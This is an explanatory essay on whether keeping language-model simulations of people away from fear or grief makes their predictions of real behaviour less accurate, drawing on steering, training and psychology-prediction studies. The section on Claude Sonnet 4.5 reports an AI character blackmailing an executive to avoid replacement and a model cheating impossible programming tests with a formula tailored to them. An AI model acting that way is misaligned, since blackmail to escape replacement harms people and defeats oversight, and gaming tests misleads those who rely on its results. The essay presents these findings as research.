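# Loss of predictive accuracy when simulated people are kept away from distress

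## Why simulated people might be kept from distress, and how accuracy could suffer

A language model (a program that predicts text) can simulate a person. Given a description of the person and a situation, it writes what that person might say or do next. Researchers use such simulations to predict the results of experiments and to forecast how people will behave in a war or a flood. Others use them to train counselors or test chatbots. Some writers on the ethics of AI think a simulated person might be able to suffer, and they propose keeping simulated minds out of fear, grief, pain and similar states. A distress restriction is any filter, prompt, training or steering that does this. But real people are often frightened or grieving, which changes how they behave, so a simulation without those states may predict their behavior badly.

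A crisis line might train volunteers with a simulated client, an AI system that plays a person seeking help, so that their first attempts are not with real callers who are thinking of suicide. The volunteers need a simulated caller who sounds hopeless and who may turn cold after a clumsy question. If the line has a welfare rule against simulating anyone in despair, they instead get a caller who is a little sad and very cooperative, and they may learn to help only people who don't need much help. Without the rule the training improves, but the worry remains that something in the system is in despair.

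### How a language model plays a person

A language model estimates what comes next in a text. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as a conditional probability, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where each w is a token (a word or part of a word). The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. To simulate a caller, a designer puts a description of the caller at the top of the text and has the model continue the caller's lines. If the model has learned well, the most likely continuation is what someone who fits the description would say.

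Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improviser rather than an actor who has studied the part, because it settles on no single character before the scene begins. In their example, a human playing twenty questions picks an object and sticks to it, while a chatbot only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. A player who regenerates the chatbot's final reveal will therefore sometimes get a different object that fits just as well. A simulated caller is likely to work the same way. Whether the caller has a sister to stay with tonight may be undecided until the volunteer asks, and a second run from the same description can produce a different person. That is partly an advantage, since real callers with similar histories differ too.

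Some models play a desperate caller better than others. A base model has been trained only to predict text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes a base model continuing a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it too. The model has David write a lukewarm reference, which requires some working account of what each of them wants and knows. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant by reinforcing helpful replies and discouraging harmful ones. Marks and colleagues think the model still simulates characters afterwards, and that post-training mostly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. So a crisis line that uses an ordinary commercial model needs it to express despair, even though its developers have worked hard to make it pleasant.

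### Four things "distress" can mean

A language model learns to represent emotions because they help it predict text. As Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one. They looked for these representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by having it write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories about it and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The result is a direction in the model's activity that represents an emotion such as fear or calm, and the researchers could check how strongly it showed up in other text.

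Expressed distress is visible in what a simulated person says or does, such as weeping or saying that nothing will help. Represented distress is information inside a model that someone is distressed, which the model uses to predict what comes next. A model can represent trouble that nobody has mentioned. Sofroniew and colleagues gave a model a message from a user who feels great after taking a painkiller and wants more, and changed only the dose, from a safe amount to a dangerous one. Activation along the model's "terrified" direction rose in the later stages of processing, although the user still sounded delighted. The user was not afraid, so the rise reflected the model's reading of the situation.

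Enacted distress is a narrower category: represented distress that drives the simulated person's own next words or acts, as opposed to a record of someone else's state. A simulated counselor talking to a terrified caller has to keep track of the terror without speaking as if terrified. Sofroniew and colleagues tested eight messages in which the user's mood differed from the mood of a fitting reply, and took readings at the end of the message and again just before the reply. The later readings predicted the emotion of the reply much better (a correlation of 0.87, against 0.59). The test was small, but the model seems to distinguish the speaker it is about to voice from the one it has just read.

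None of these measurements can detect felt distress, meaning conscious suffering, and Sofroniew and colleagues stress that their findings do not imply any subjective experience. They also looked for a lasting emotional state belonging to one character, such as grief that persists while the character talks about lunch, and did not find one. The directions mostly tracked whatever emotion was relevant to the current phrase. The search is not conclusive, because a model might still recover a character's mood from earlier text when it needs to.

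### The case for keeping them calm

The main argument for restriction is known as "mind crime", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of part of the book, gives the standard example of an AI that simulates humans in its own mind to learn about human psychology, then quickly destroys them. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an encyclopedia-style page, sets out the version associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, starting with the example of modeling an airplane. A rough model needs only the plane's shape, mass and engine power, but a model good enough for engineers has to track the air flowing over the wings. As the predictions improve, the computation looks more and more like a detailed simulation of a plane in flight.

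This becomes a moral problem when the thing being predicted is a person instead of a plane. If the best available predictor of a man named Fred works partly the way his mind does, running it might create a person, though not necessarily Fred. If Fred may be unhappy, a machine comparing hypotheses about him could run thousands or millions of unhappy versions and erase each one as the evidence made it unlikely.

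The weak step in the argument is the claim that predicting people accurately requires simulating them in mind-like detail. An insurer can predict deaths from a table without simulating anyone who could suffer. It is much less clear whether anything like a table could predict an hour of conversation with a suicidal stranger. The argument also mainly concerns very advanced machines. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) says only that it is not obvious whether present or near-term AIs are conscious to some degree.

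Yudkowsky's preferred safeguard is a "nonperson predicate", a test that looks at a computation and returns either "not a person" or "don't know". It must never return "not a person" for a computation that is a person. A test that always returned "don't know" would be safe but useless, so the predicate also has to clear models of humans that are good enough for the job. According to Arbital, this is likely to be difficult because philosophers disagree deeply about which programs are conscious, and because a capable system that cannot use the obvious ways of modeling people may use an unusual method that still encodes a person. The fallback on the same page is to build systems that do not model minds in much detail, which means deliberately giving up accuracy about people.

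Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist then at Oxford, considered the same trade-off in brain emulation, the hypothetical copying of a whole brain's working structure into software. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. If pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail may be cruel too. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg suggested giving emulated animals virtual painkillers, or leaving pain systems out of the simulation, on a "better safe than sorry" principle. Sandberg explained in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* that virtual painkillers could work better than real ones because the programmer omits the signals that correspond to pain. The article objects that this covers only suffering that comes from pain.

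Preventing distress can also make a simulation less accurate. *Can software suffer?* (2014), the publisher's announcement of Sandberg's paper, lists among its questions whether emulations are accurate enough to be worthwhile scientific tools and whether they can suffer, and the two are hard to separate. A rat squeals and runs when someone pinches its tail. An emulated rat with no pain signals presumably does neither, which may not matter in a study of maze learning but would ruin a study of injury. Ars Technica asked Sandberg what would count as evidence that an emulated animal was not conscious, and the simplest case Sandberg offered was internal activity unlike the real animal's. That would be reassuring about suffering, but it would also mean that the simulation was not close at all.

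Some simulations are meant to test how a person responds to distress. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, an emulated human whose makers want to know whether her goals will stay safe under pressure. The makers subject her to social exclusion, betrayal and bereavement, and adjust her mind when she fails. Bradley and Saad argue that this plausibly wrongs her, since nearly all the suffering is avoidable and little of it is for her benefit. But if the makers spared her the bereavement, they would not learn how she behaves when bereaved.

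Some writers on AI welfare want developers to train the AIs people ordinarily use to have happy personas, or at least not actively sad ones, in case a persona's mood carries over into whatever the system experiences. They recognize that a character could be sad and pretend otherwise, so they suggest probing the AI for signs of pretense. Such training would probably do little to make an assistant worse at drafting emails. But if a crisis line gave happy personas to all the simulated callers it uses for training, none of them would be useful for practice.

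### Whether a played character suffers

One could reply that there is nobody to protect. An actress who plays a bereaved mother every night has not lost a child, and on this view the simulated caller's despair is no more real than hers. Bostrom and Shulman accept much of this, and think well-off digital actors could permissibly play characters who suffer pain or bereavement, as human actors do. Shanahan and colleagues offer some support on different grounds, describing a chatbot as role-play "all the way down", with no true self behind the roles it plays.

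Bostrom and Shulman make an exception for a kind of "method acting" in which the digital mind builds an inner model of the character and that model suffers, perhaps without the actor feeling any discomfort. The writer Grace Kind raises a similar concern in *Simulacra Welfare* (2025), which imagines an AI model trained to speak as Clark, a software engineer with a dog called Rufus. When a human author writes an unhappy character, readers can assume some distance between the author's state of mind and the character's. Kind argues that this assumption is not justified for an AI.

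Kind's example also counts against happy personas. Clark sincerely insists on being human and is wrong, so Clark's insistence on being happy would be no better evidence. A developer could run many cheerful Clarks while the underlying model felt bad, if it feels anything at all. So the actor reply is fairly strong for a shallow performance, where the model strings together the usual phrases of despair. It is weaker for a performance that depends on a rich inner model of the caller, which may be what makes the caller good enough to learn from.

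### Where a restriction acts

The four kinds of distress restriction act at different points, and they reach different kinds of distress:

- Training acts earliest, before anyone has described a caller. It changes the stored numbers that fix the model's behavior, so it can affect every character the model plays afterwards.
- A prompt acts at the start of a run. The designer adds a line such as "the caller remains calm" to the text the model continues. Its hold can loosen, because the conversation keeps adding to the description and may overwrite it.
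- Activation steering acts while the model computes each token. An engineer adds or subtracts a direction in the model's internal activity, such as the one for calm, and Sofroniew and colleagues found that this can change what the model does.
- A filter acts on text, either before the model reads it or after the model has written it. It may block a distressed reply outright, or discard it and ask for another.

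Filtering the output removes only expressed distress. The model has already done the computation that produced a despairing line, so if that computation involved felt distress, the filter doesn't prevent it. Marks and colleagues warn that training an assistant to appear emotionless could backfire, because the model may infer a character who has feelings and hides them. A simulated caller would then sound fine while the model still represented the caller's distress. Steering changes the representation directly, but it can change more than intended. Pushing the model toward calm might also weaken its representation of other people's fear, and a simulated husband might then fail to notice that his wife is terrified.

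### Fidelity and how a restriction lowers it

Fidelity is how closely simulated people match real ones in averages, variety and response to circumstances. For a town under a flood warning, the average is the share of residents who leave. Variety is the mix of people who leave and stay, and their reasons. Response to circumstances is how both change when the river rises another meter.

Designers often check a simulation by asking people whether it seems realistic, which is a weak test of fidelity. Raters usually read one transcript at a time. If seven in ten real residents are calm, each calm simulated resident is plausible, and a rater can't tell from any single transcript that the frightened three in ten never appear. Raters also compare the transcript with their idea of how such people talk, which may come from the same films and novels the model learned from. Internal consistency is also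 weak evidence, because, as in the twenty-questions game, each answer can fit the earlier ones even if the answerer never chose an object. A better test compares many simulated people with many real ones, then changes the circumstances to see whether both groups change in the same way.

The loss itself takes one line of arithmetic. People in a given situation are in various states, and each state carries its own chance of an act:

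P(act) = sum over states of P(state) × P(act given state)

A restriction that keeps every simulated person calm gives calm a probability of 1 and every other state a probability of 0, so the sum over states reduces to P(act given calm).

In an invented example, a town of 100 people hears a flood warning, and 30 of them are frightened. If 80% of the frightened people and 20% of the calm people leave home, the true rate of leaving is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, or 38%. A simulation that keeps everyone calm would predict 20%. A planner who relied on it would expect 20 people on the road, but there would be 38, and 24 of them would be frightened.

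With just these two states, the error equals the share of people who are distressed multiplied by the difference distress makes to the rate of the act, which here is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percentage points. If nobody is distressed, or if distress doesn't change what people do, the restriction causes no error. One of those conditions is probably close to true for many uses, such as predicting which brand of soap a shopper picks. The error grows as more people become distressed. If the river rises until 60 of the 100 are frightened and the other figures stay the same, the true rate climbs to 56% while the calm-only forecast stays at 20%.

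A restriction that blocks only some distress causes only part of the error. Suppose a filter catches half of the frightened residents and discards those runs. That leaves 15 frightened people and 70 calm ones, of whom 26 leave, so the forecast is about 31%. A calm-only simulation can also get the average right by luck. Suppose half of the 30 frightened residents freeze and never leave, and the other half leave at a rate of 40%. The true total is then 6 + 14 = 20 in 100, which matches the calm-only forecast, but the simulation omits the 15 people who freeze and will need to be rescued.

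The arithmetic also assumes that a model told to be calm behaves like the town's calm residents, which may not be true. Marks and colleagues argue that models infer a whole character from a little evidence about its behavior. A person who stays calm as floodwater reaches the door might be experienced with floods, drunk, or in denial, and the model could infer any of these. The restricted forecast could therefore be above or below 20%.

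A forecaster might still get the rate right without simulating anyone in distress. The frightened residents add 24 points to the total, and under the formula the total is the same whether that figure comes from simulating them or from a record of earlier floods. The record can supply the figure only if somebody counted what frightened people did in a flood much like this one.

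## Suppressing distress in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemma 3

The more distress changes what a simulated person does, the more predictive accuracy is lost by restricting it. Two experiments from 2026 reduced distress in a language model, with different results. Sofroniew and colleagues made a character played by Claude Sonnet 4.5 calmer or more desperate, and its choices changed drastically. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 to stop despairing over puzzles, and its scores on a test of emotional understanding did not drop.

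Both results can be right, because acting from distress and answering questions about distress are different abilities. The Claude result suggests that a simulated caller who can't despair will make the wrong choices, while the Gemma result suggests that a model might lose its own despair and still predict what a despairing caller would do.

### How steering works

Sofroniew and colleagues extracted a direction from Claude's stories for each of the 171 emotions and called these directions "emotion vectors". They derived each vector from 1,200 stories, 12 on each of 100 topics. Claude had to write the stories without using the emotion's name or its synonyms, so it conveyed desperation through details such as a character refreshing his bank balance every hour or chewing his cheek in a pawn shop. The researchers averaged the model's activity over each story from the fiftieth token onward, because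 the emotion should be apparent by then. They also removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral dialogues, because these patterns sometimes changed the readings for reasons unrelated to emotion.

Activation steering adds a multiple of the vector back in while the model is writing:

new activity = old activity + s × N × v

Here v is the vector scaled to length 1, N is the typical size of the model's activity at that layer (one stage of its processing), and s is the strength. A strength of 0.05 adds a vector 5% as large as the typical activity, and a negative strength pushes the activity away from the emotion. The prompt and the model's weights stay the same.

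As a check, the researchers had the model complete "He feels" about an unspecified man. Without steering, it described him as frustrated and defeated. When steered toward calm, it described him leaning back with his hands behind his head. Strong steering can also damage the model's grasp of the situation. When the researchers applied the "blissful" vector at a strength of 0.3 to a description of defrauding elderly people, Claude called it "a delightful and heartwarming activity". Steering strong enough to remove a simulated person's fear might therefore also keep the model from recognizing the danger. The experiments on blackmail and cheating used strengths of 0.1 or less.

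### Blackmail and cheating

In the blackmail scenario, Claude plays Alex, an AI that handles email at a fictional company. Alex learns from the emails that another system will soon replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, is having an affair. Alex can threaten to expose Kyle or choose not to. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognized the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone.

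They also set Claude programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. In one, Claude had to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast. The lists in the tests all happened to be evenly spaced, so Claude could cheat with a formula that works only on such lists. The rates for the two cases were:

| Steering at strength 0.05 | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
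| Toward calm | 0% | 0% |
| Away from desperation | 0% | 0% |
| Toward desperation | 72% | 100% |
| Away from calm | 66% | 100% |

A forecaster who kept Alex calm would predict no blackmail, although the unrestricted character tries it in about one run in five. Cheating on the wider set of seven programming tasks also rose with desperation, from about 5% when the researchers pushed hard against it (a strength of −0.1) to about 70% when they pushed equally hard toward it. The model cheated about 65% of the time when they suppressed calm and about 10% when they strengthened it.

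The effect of a restriction depends heavily on which emotion it removes. Steering toward either happiness or sadness reduced blackmail, so a bad mood alone was not the cause. Steering slightly toward anger increased blackmail, but steering strongly toward it made Alex send news of the affair to the whole company, which lowered the blackmail rate because Alex no longer had a secret to threaten with. Steering away from nervousness increased blackmail because Alex lost its qualms. A welfare rule that suppressed anxiety could therefore make simulated people more ruthless than real ones, though its designers presumably expected them to be milder.

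The distress behind these choices didn't always show: when the researchers steered Claude toward desperation in the list task, it cheated every time, but its written reasoning stayed composed. Steering it away from calm was easier to spot because it produced outbursts in capital letters. A filter that searches for distressed language would miss the composed runs. This would help accuracy by preserving the behavior, but it wouldn't reduce the represented distress that produced the cheating.

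These rates are for an AI character who is about to be replaced. Nobody knows how often a human employee in a comparable position would blackmail someone, so nobody can say whether 22% or 72% is closer to human behavior. The experiment does establish that the model's representation of distress can change a character's decisions as well as its tone.

### A grieving man without his grief

A smaller test by Sofroniew and colleagues comes closer to restricting a simulated human's distress. The prompt describes David, whose beloved grandmother died last week, and his friend Alice, who knows he is sad and offers to help. Without steering, David says he feels lost. When the researchers steer against sadness, he tells Alice, "I'm so glad you're here. I'm really excited about this."

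The prompt still described a man in mourning. A real person who is coping well might thank Alice and talk about the funeral, but the simulated David seems unaware of the death. A model kept calm can therefore behave very differently from a calm person, although the flood example in the previous section assumed that it would behave like the town's calm residents.

Steering against fear gave a less absurd result. In another prompt, David owes $30,000 to a man who has threatened to kill him. The steered David still reports the debt and the threat correctly, but describes himself as being in "a bit of a bind". That transcript alone might seem plausible, since some people do understate their troubles. The missing fear would become a problem if the simulation then had to predict whether David calls the police or leaves town.

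The researchers also made vectors for emotions that a situation implies but the speaker doesn't show. When they steered toward hidden sadness, David insisted he was fine and wanted to be left alone, which sounds much more like a mourner than the excited David. It's doubtful that this improves welfare, however, because these vectors still carry information about the hidden emotion. All of this evidence comes from single sample replies, which nobody compared with what bereaved or threatened people say.

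### The speaker's emotion and the other person's

Sofroniew and colleagues studied how a model distinguishes a speaker's own emotion from the other speaker's. They generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and assigned each speaker an emotion at random, because moods often match in ordinary conversation, which would make it hard to tell whose emotion a vector represents. They then computed one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other speaker's.

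For the same emotion, the two vectors are nearly orthogonal, meaning nearly at right angles. Suppose p is the direction for "the speaker is afraid", o is the direction for "the other person is afraid", and h is the model's current activity. If p and o are exactly at right angles, then p · o = 0, and subtracting some amount a of the speaker's fear leaves the reading of the other person's fear unchanged:

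(h − a p) · o = h · o − a (p · o) = h · o

An engineer could then, in principle, remove a simulated husband's own fear while the model keeps the information that his wife is terrified. This is the best evidence so far that enacted distress can be separated from knowledge of someone else's distress. But the equation holds only at the layer where the engineer intervenes. Later layers combine the directions, so changing the husband's fear could still alter how he responds to his wife's.

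The researchers steered Claude's reply to a neutral greeting, "Hi, Claude". With the vector for the speaker's own fear, Claude wrote as a frightened person begging for help. With the vector for the other person's fear, it told the user that they were safe. The vector for another person's emotion therefore seems to represent a reaction to that emotion as well as the emotion itself. Among the vectors for the speaker's own emotions, the most similar to it were "valiant" and "vigilant", which suit a protector, but also "paranoid", "trapped" and "afraid". The similarities were weak, at 0.27 or less on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Still, a husband may protect his wife partly because he comes to feel some of her fear, and keeping a simulated husband away from distress could remove that part of his motive.

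Neither set of vectors is specific to one character. When the researchers relabeled the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2", they got nearly the same vectors. Claude therefore probably uses much the same representation of desperation for a human caller as for Alex, so the blackmail result is relevant to simulated people too. If so, steering an assistant away from desperation will have the same effect on every character the assistant plays, unless the developer turns the steering off for their lines.

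The vectors in the blackmail experiment were less specific than those from the dialogues. They came from stories, and although they mostly resemble the vectors for a speaker's own emotion, they also respond to the emotions of people the speaker mentions. In 16 test passages about two people in different moods, activation of the vector for one person's emotion rose again when a later word such as "her" referred back to that person. Steering with these vectors could make a simulated person's account of a frightened friend less accurate. Sofroniew and colleagues also warn that suppressing all negative emotion during training might leave a model unable to recognize or respond to situations that call for concern.

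### Training Gemma 3 to stay calm

Gemma 3 often expresses frustration when its answers are repeatedly rejected. Soligo and colleagues gave several models tasks, including unsolvable number puzzles, and rejected every answer for up to eight turns. A second AI model scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10, with 5 or more counting as high. Gemma's 27-billion-parameter version reached that level in over 70% of the eight-turn puzzle runs, compared with below 1% for every model outside Gemma and its commercial relative Gemini. Gemma's most extreme replies turned into capital letters, sad faces and pleas to stop.

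Gemma's habit of expressing frustration seems to come from post-training. Soligo and colleagues had base models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families continue the same half-written replies, and all three showed broadly similar levels of frustration. Post-training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo. Developers may therefore have already imposed a mild distress restriction on some models, though this comparison doesn't measure how that affects their predictions of people.

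Two remedies did little to reduce Gemma's distress. Reassuring messages, such as telling Gemma that it is naturally calm when puzzles are tricky, lowered its average score in three-turn conversations from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of replies still scored 5 or more. Training Gemma to imitate 650 calm replies also failed. A variant of this training that used the tone of an enthusiastic teacher slightly increased distress, possibly because its longer answers left more room for emotional language.

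The remedy that worked was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. Soligo and colleagues used 280 pairs, each with a calm and a frustrated reply to the same kind of impossible puzzle. If π is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, the training increases this quantity:

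log [π(calm) / π₀(calm)] − log [π(frustrated) / π₀(frustrated)]

The second term makes the frustrated reply less likely relative to the calm one. Plain imitation has no such term, which may be why it failed. Across the evaluations, high-frustration replies fell from 35% to 0.3%. The training pairs covered only number puzzles, yet Gemma also became calmer when the researchers rejected its answers to factual and opinion questions. Some of the preferred replies were not very calm. In one that scored 0 for frustration, Gemma says it feels terrible about sending the user on a wild goose chase.

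The trained model kept its scores in mathematics, science and reasoning, and on EmoBench, which tests how well models understand emotions and apply that understanding. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a calm model that still understands people, but it is weak evidence that the model can simulate distressed people accurately. A model can correctly identify why a widow is angry and still be poor at predicting what she will write in her next letter. Soligo and colleagues did not test Gemma on predicting what real distressed people said or did.

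Gemma might also have learned only to hide its frustration. To check, the researchers collected about 1,200 emotion words from Gemma's vocabulary, used its internal activity to score each word, and compared the scores with those from ordinary chats. They had the original and the trained model process the same long, frustrated conversation, so that any difference could not come from the trained model's calmer writing. In the original, the anger score averaged 0.6 standard deviations above normal by the end of the first turn. In the trained model, no negative emotion averaged more than 0.2 standard deviations above normal at any point.

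A second check also suggested that training had changed more than Gemma's choice of words. Adjusting only layers 30 to 35, near the middle, worked almost as well as adjusting every layer. Adjusting the last 20 layers was not enough, though it should have been if only word choice had changed, because those layers are nearest the output.

The training lowered represented distress without lowering the EmoBench score. It may have reduced Gemma's own frustration while leaving its knowledge of other people's frustration intact. The near-orthogonal vectors in Claude suggest this is possible, but the word scores don't distinguish between speakers, and nobody has looked for separate vectors in the trained Gemma. The model may instead represent everyone's distress more faintly, and EmoBench may be too coarse to detect the change.

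The training did not remove Gemma's distress completely. Soligo and colleagues took replies that scored 7 or more, cut them off 200 tokens before the end, reworded them, and had the trained model continue them. The continuation still scored 5 or more in 38% of cases, a lower rate than the original Gemma's and about the same as the base model's. The training mostly stops Gemma from becoming despairing, and does much less once the text already expresses despair.

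Designers usually write despair into a simulated caller's description, so the trained Gemma might still play a hopeless caller quite well. That would help train volunteers but defeat the purpose of a welfare rule. Nobody has tested whether Gemma can play such a caller. The distressed openings were a chatbot's outbursts about its own failures, and in the open-ended tests of anger, fear, depression and frustration, the researchers told the AI questioning Gemma to avoid role-play.

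### Why Qwen2.5 resisted steering

A model can also portray distress when instructed to but fail when steered toward it. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to add emotions to a model's replies to descriptions of everyday events, either by instructing it to reply with a particular emotion or by steering it without that instruction. When instructed, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B expressed the four negative emotions in 87% to 96% of test cases. When steered, it expressed sadness in 4.9% of cases, disgust in 3.7%, anger in 0.6% and fear in none. Steering toward happiness and surprise worked more than 92% of the time.

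Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training "likely" makes Qwen resist steering, but they did not compare it with a version that lacked the training. Safety training would have to block anger from steering while allowing it on request, which is possible but odd. Qwen's resistance is also not universal. Steering Meta's Llama 3.2, another post-trained assistant, toward the same four emotions worked in 93% to 97% of cases. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), 190 people rated text from other steered models, and the effects were strongest for disgust and fear.

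When Wang and colleagues adjusted selected components inside Qwen instead of steering it with a single vector, sadness appeared in 57% of replies, fear in 41%, anger in 18% and disgust in all of them. The model could evidently produce these emotions, so the usual vectors for negative emotions may have worked poorly on it. A designer who tested Qwen only by steering would wrongly conclude that it can't play a frightened person. Blocking steering toward fear would also not stop anyone from asking the model to express it.

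### The missing comparison with real people

A direct test would run one simulator on the same people and situations with and without a distress restriction, then compare both sets of predictions with what the people actually did. No published study appears to have done this.

*EmoPatient* (2026) compares simulated palliative-care patients with and without added direction of their emotions. In the sample conversations, the basic patient reacts to bad news with restraint, and fixed emotional instructions change that only a little. The fully directed patient shows more of the shock, fear and mixed feelings that the researchers associate with real consultations. Emotional direction clearly affects how the simulated patients respond, but the basic patient was never restricted from showing distress, and sample conversations can't show which version is closer to real patients on average.

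The closest study, *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (Fan, 2026), examines a lack of control, which is a milder state than grief or terror. It uses "digital twins", simulated survey respondents built from detailed profiles of real people. In an earlier experiment, people and their twins wrote about a time when they either had or lacked control over events, then answered questions. Fan repeated this with 100 twins on a small Llama model. In some runs the twins did the writing, and in others Fan skipped it and steered the model with a vector made from the human participants' texts.

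The twins overreacted even without steering. On a seven-point scale, writing about powerlessness lowered people's sense of control by 0.31 points, compared with 0.63 for Fan's twins and 1.00 for the twins in the earlier experiment, which ran on a larger model. Fatigue rose by 0.18 points in people, 0.43 in Fan's twins and 0.88 in the earlier twins. When twins overreact like this, a restriction that only dampened their reaction could bring their averages closer to the human ones. Steering made the exaggeration worse, since even the weakest steering toward powerlessness had a larger effect than the writing did. The rise in Claude's blackmail rate from 22% to 72% may likewise overstate the effect of desperation on people.

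Fan also steered twins in the opposite direction, toward feeling in control, which is the closest the study comes to restricting distress. Compared with unsteered twins who had also skipped the writing task, these twins reported more control, as intended, but less desire for a predictable life, which the writing task had not reliably changed. Steering meant only to make the twins feel less helpless would therefore have changed their preferences too.

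Leaving out the writing task was enough to make Fan's unsteered twins report as much fatigue as twins who had written about being powerless. Many practical restrictions on distress would also change the prompt or remove an upsetting part of the scenario. A researcher comparing the restricted and unrestricted versions could easily attribute an error to the lack of distress when the missing text had caused it.

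## Predicting participants in psychology experiments

Fan's results were hard to interpret because leaving out the upsetting text had its own effect. Comparing a base model with the assistant that developers make from it avoids this problem, because both can read the same text. The comparison is also a rough test of a mild restriction on distress, since post-training seems to have made Qwen and OLMo less prone to frustration in Soligo and colleagues' tests.

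*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on how well they predicted people's behavior in psychology experiments. The post-trained models were slightly but consistently worse. Avoiding distress probably accounts for little of the loss, because post-training also changes how models reason and use language, and most of the experiments had little to do with emotion.

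### What Psych-201 contains

Binz and colleagues built their dataset, Psych-201, from experiments that other researchers contributed. It holds 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants. Each entry is a plain-language transcript of one person's whole session, including the instructions, what they saw and what they did. In one experiment, participants looked at strings of letters and pressed E for a real English word or R for anything else. One participant correctly pressed R for "bunkpunk" and then incorrectly pressed R for "seaplane".

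A good model of people must assign some probability to mistakes like that. The researchers ran each model on transcripts from participants they had set aside for testing, and recorded the probability it gave to each response. The model always saw the participant's real earlier responses, so it only had to predict the next one rather than simulate a whole session.

### Scoring the predictions

Binz and colleagues scored the models by negative log-likelihood:

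NLL = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here n is the number of responses, and each p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual response. Lower scores are better. A model that gave every actual response a probability of 1 would score 0, while confident mistakes raise the score sharply.

Suppose a participant in the word experiment presses the wrong key one time in five. A base model gives the correct key a probability of 80% every time, and an assistant gives it 95%. These figures are invented, but they lead to realistic scores:

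- Base model: 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50
- Assistant: 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 3.00 = 0.64

Cohen's d divides such a difference between two averages by the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. The pooled standard deviation is about 0.92 here, so d = 0.14 / 0.92, or about 0.15. Psychologists usually call a d of around 0.2 a small effect. But this assistant predicts a 5% mistake rate when the true rate is 20%. Predictions about an uncommon act can therefore be far off even when d is small, and what distressed people do is often uncommon.

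### Base models against assistants

Binz and colleagues calculated d for each experiment and averaged the results. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, made predictions worse by an average of 0.11. Training models to reason step by step made predictions worse by 0.14, and training them to handle images did so by 0.07. The base model predicted better in almost every direct comparison across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The assistants did even worse in the chat format that developers intend for them.

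The gap has also grown. For instruction tuning, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The newer assistants trail their own base models by more, but those base models improved over the same period, so the newer assistants are not necessarily worse at predicting people than the old ones. All of these are open models, and nobody has published the same comparison for the leading commercial ones.

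One possible explanation is that assistants are overconfident. The assistant in the invented example has only this fault. Like the base model, it assigns the highest probability to the correct key, so both would predict the participant's response correctly 80% of the time. If overconfidence were the whole problem, a researcher could fix it by flattening the assistant's probabilities.

Binz and colleagues checked this on experiments where people chose from a fixed set of options. They counted how often people chose the option that each model rated most likely. The post-trained models did worse on this measure too, so post-training must have changed which option was rated most likely in some cases. This is a more serious fault in a simulation than flattened probabilities, which leave the options in the same order.

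### Personal details in the prompt

Designers often try to make a simulated person more accurate by adding details about the real one. Binz and colleagues tested this by starting each transcript with a short interview that gave the participant's age, gender, nationality and education, along with clinical diagnoses and questionnaire answers where available. The details had little effect, ranging from a loss of 0.02 to a gain of 0.02 depending on the model.

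The model's input also included everything the participant had done so far. After a hundred rounds of a gambling game, that record is good evidence of how cautiously someone plays, and a diagnosis may add little to it. A simulated caller on a crisis line starts with only a description, so writing "depressed" in the prompt could still help there.

Descriptions have not worked well on their own either. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two open models answer 42 questions from the European Social Survey as people from 30 countries. The answers reflected assumptions about the country more than the attitudes of the person described. A designer who describes a grieving widow in Portugal may get answers based on the model's general idea of Portugal.

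Simulated people also tend to be too similar. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, reviewed 21 studies and found that fewer than half had checked whether their simulated populations varied as much as real ones. Most of those that checked found less variation. *The Average Patient* (2026) describes a similar problem in simulated psychiatric patients, whose answers cluster around the severity the prompt implies. If most people in a population are coping, a simulation of the typical person will leave out those who aren't, even if nobody has restricted the distress it can show.

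### How much of the gap concerns distress

Binz and colleagues sorted their experiments into domains such as memory, moral judgment, risky choice and economic games, none of them clinical or emotional. The assistants lost accuracy in every domain, most of all in reasoning and in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well on language tasks because they are models of human language, and that training models to reason correctly overwrites the shortcuts and biases that people use. Neither explanation involves emotion.

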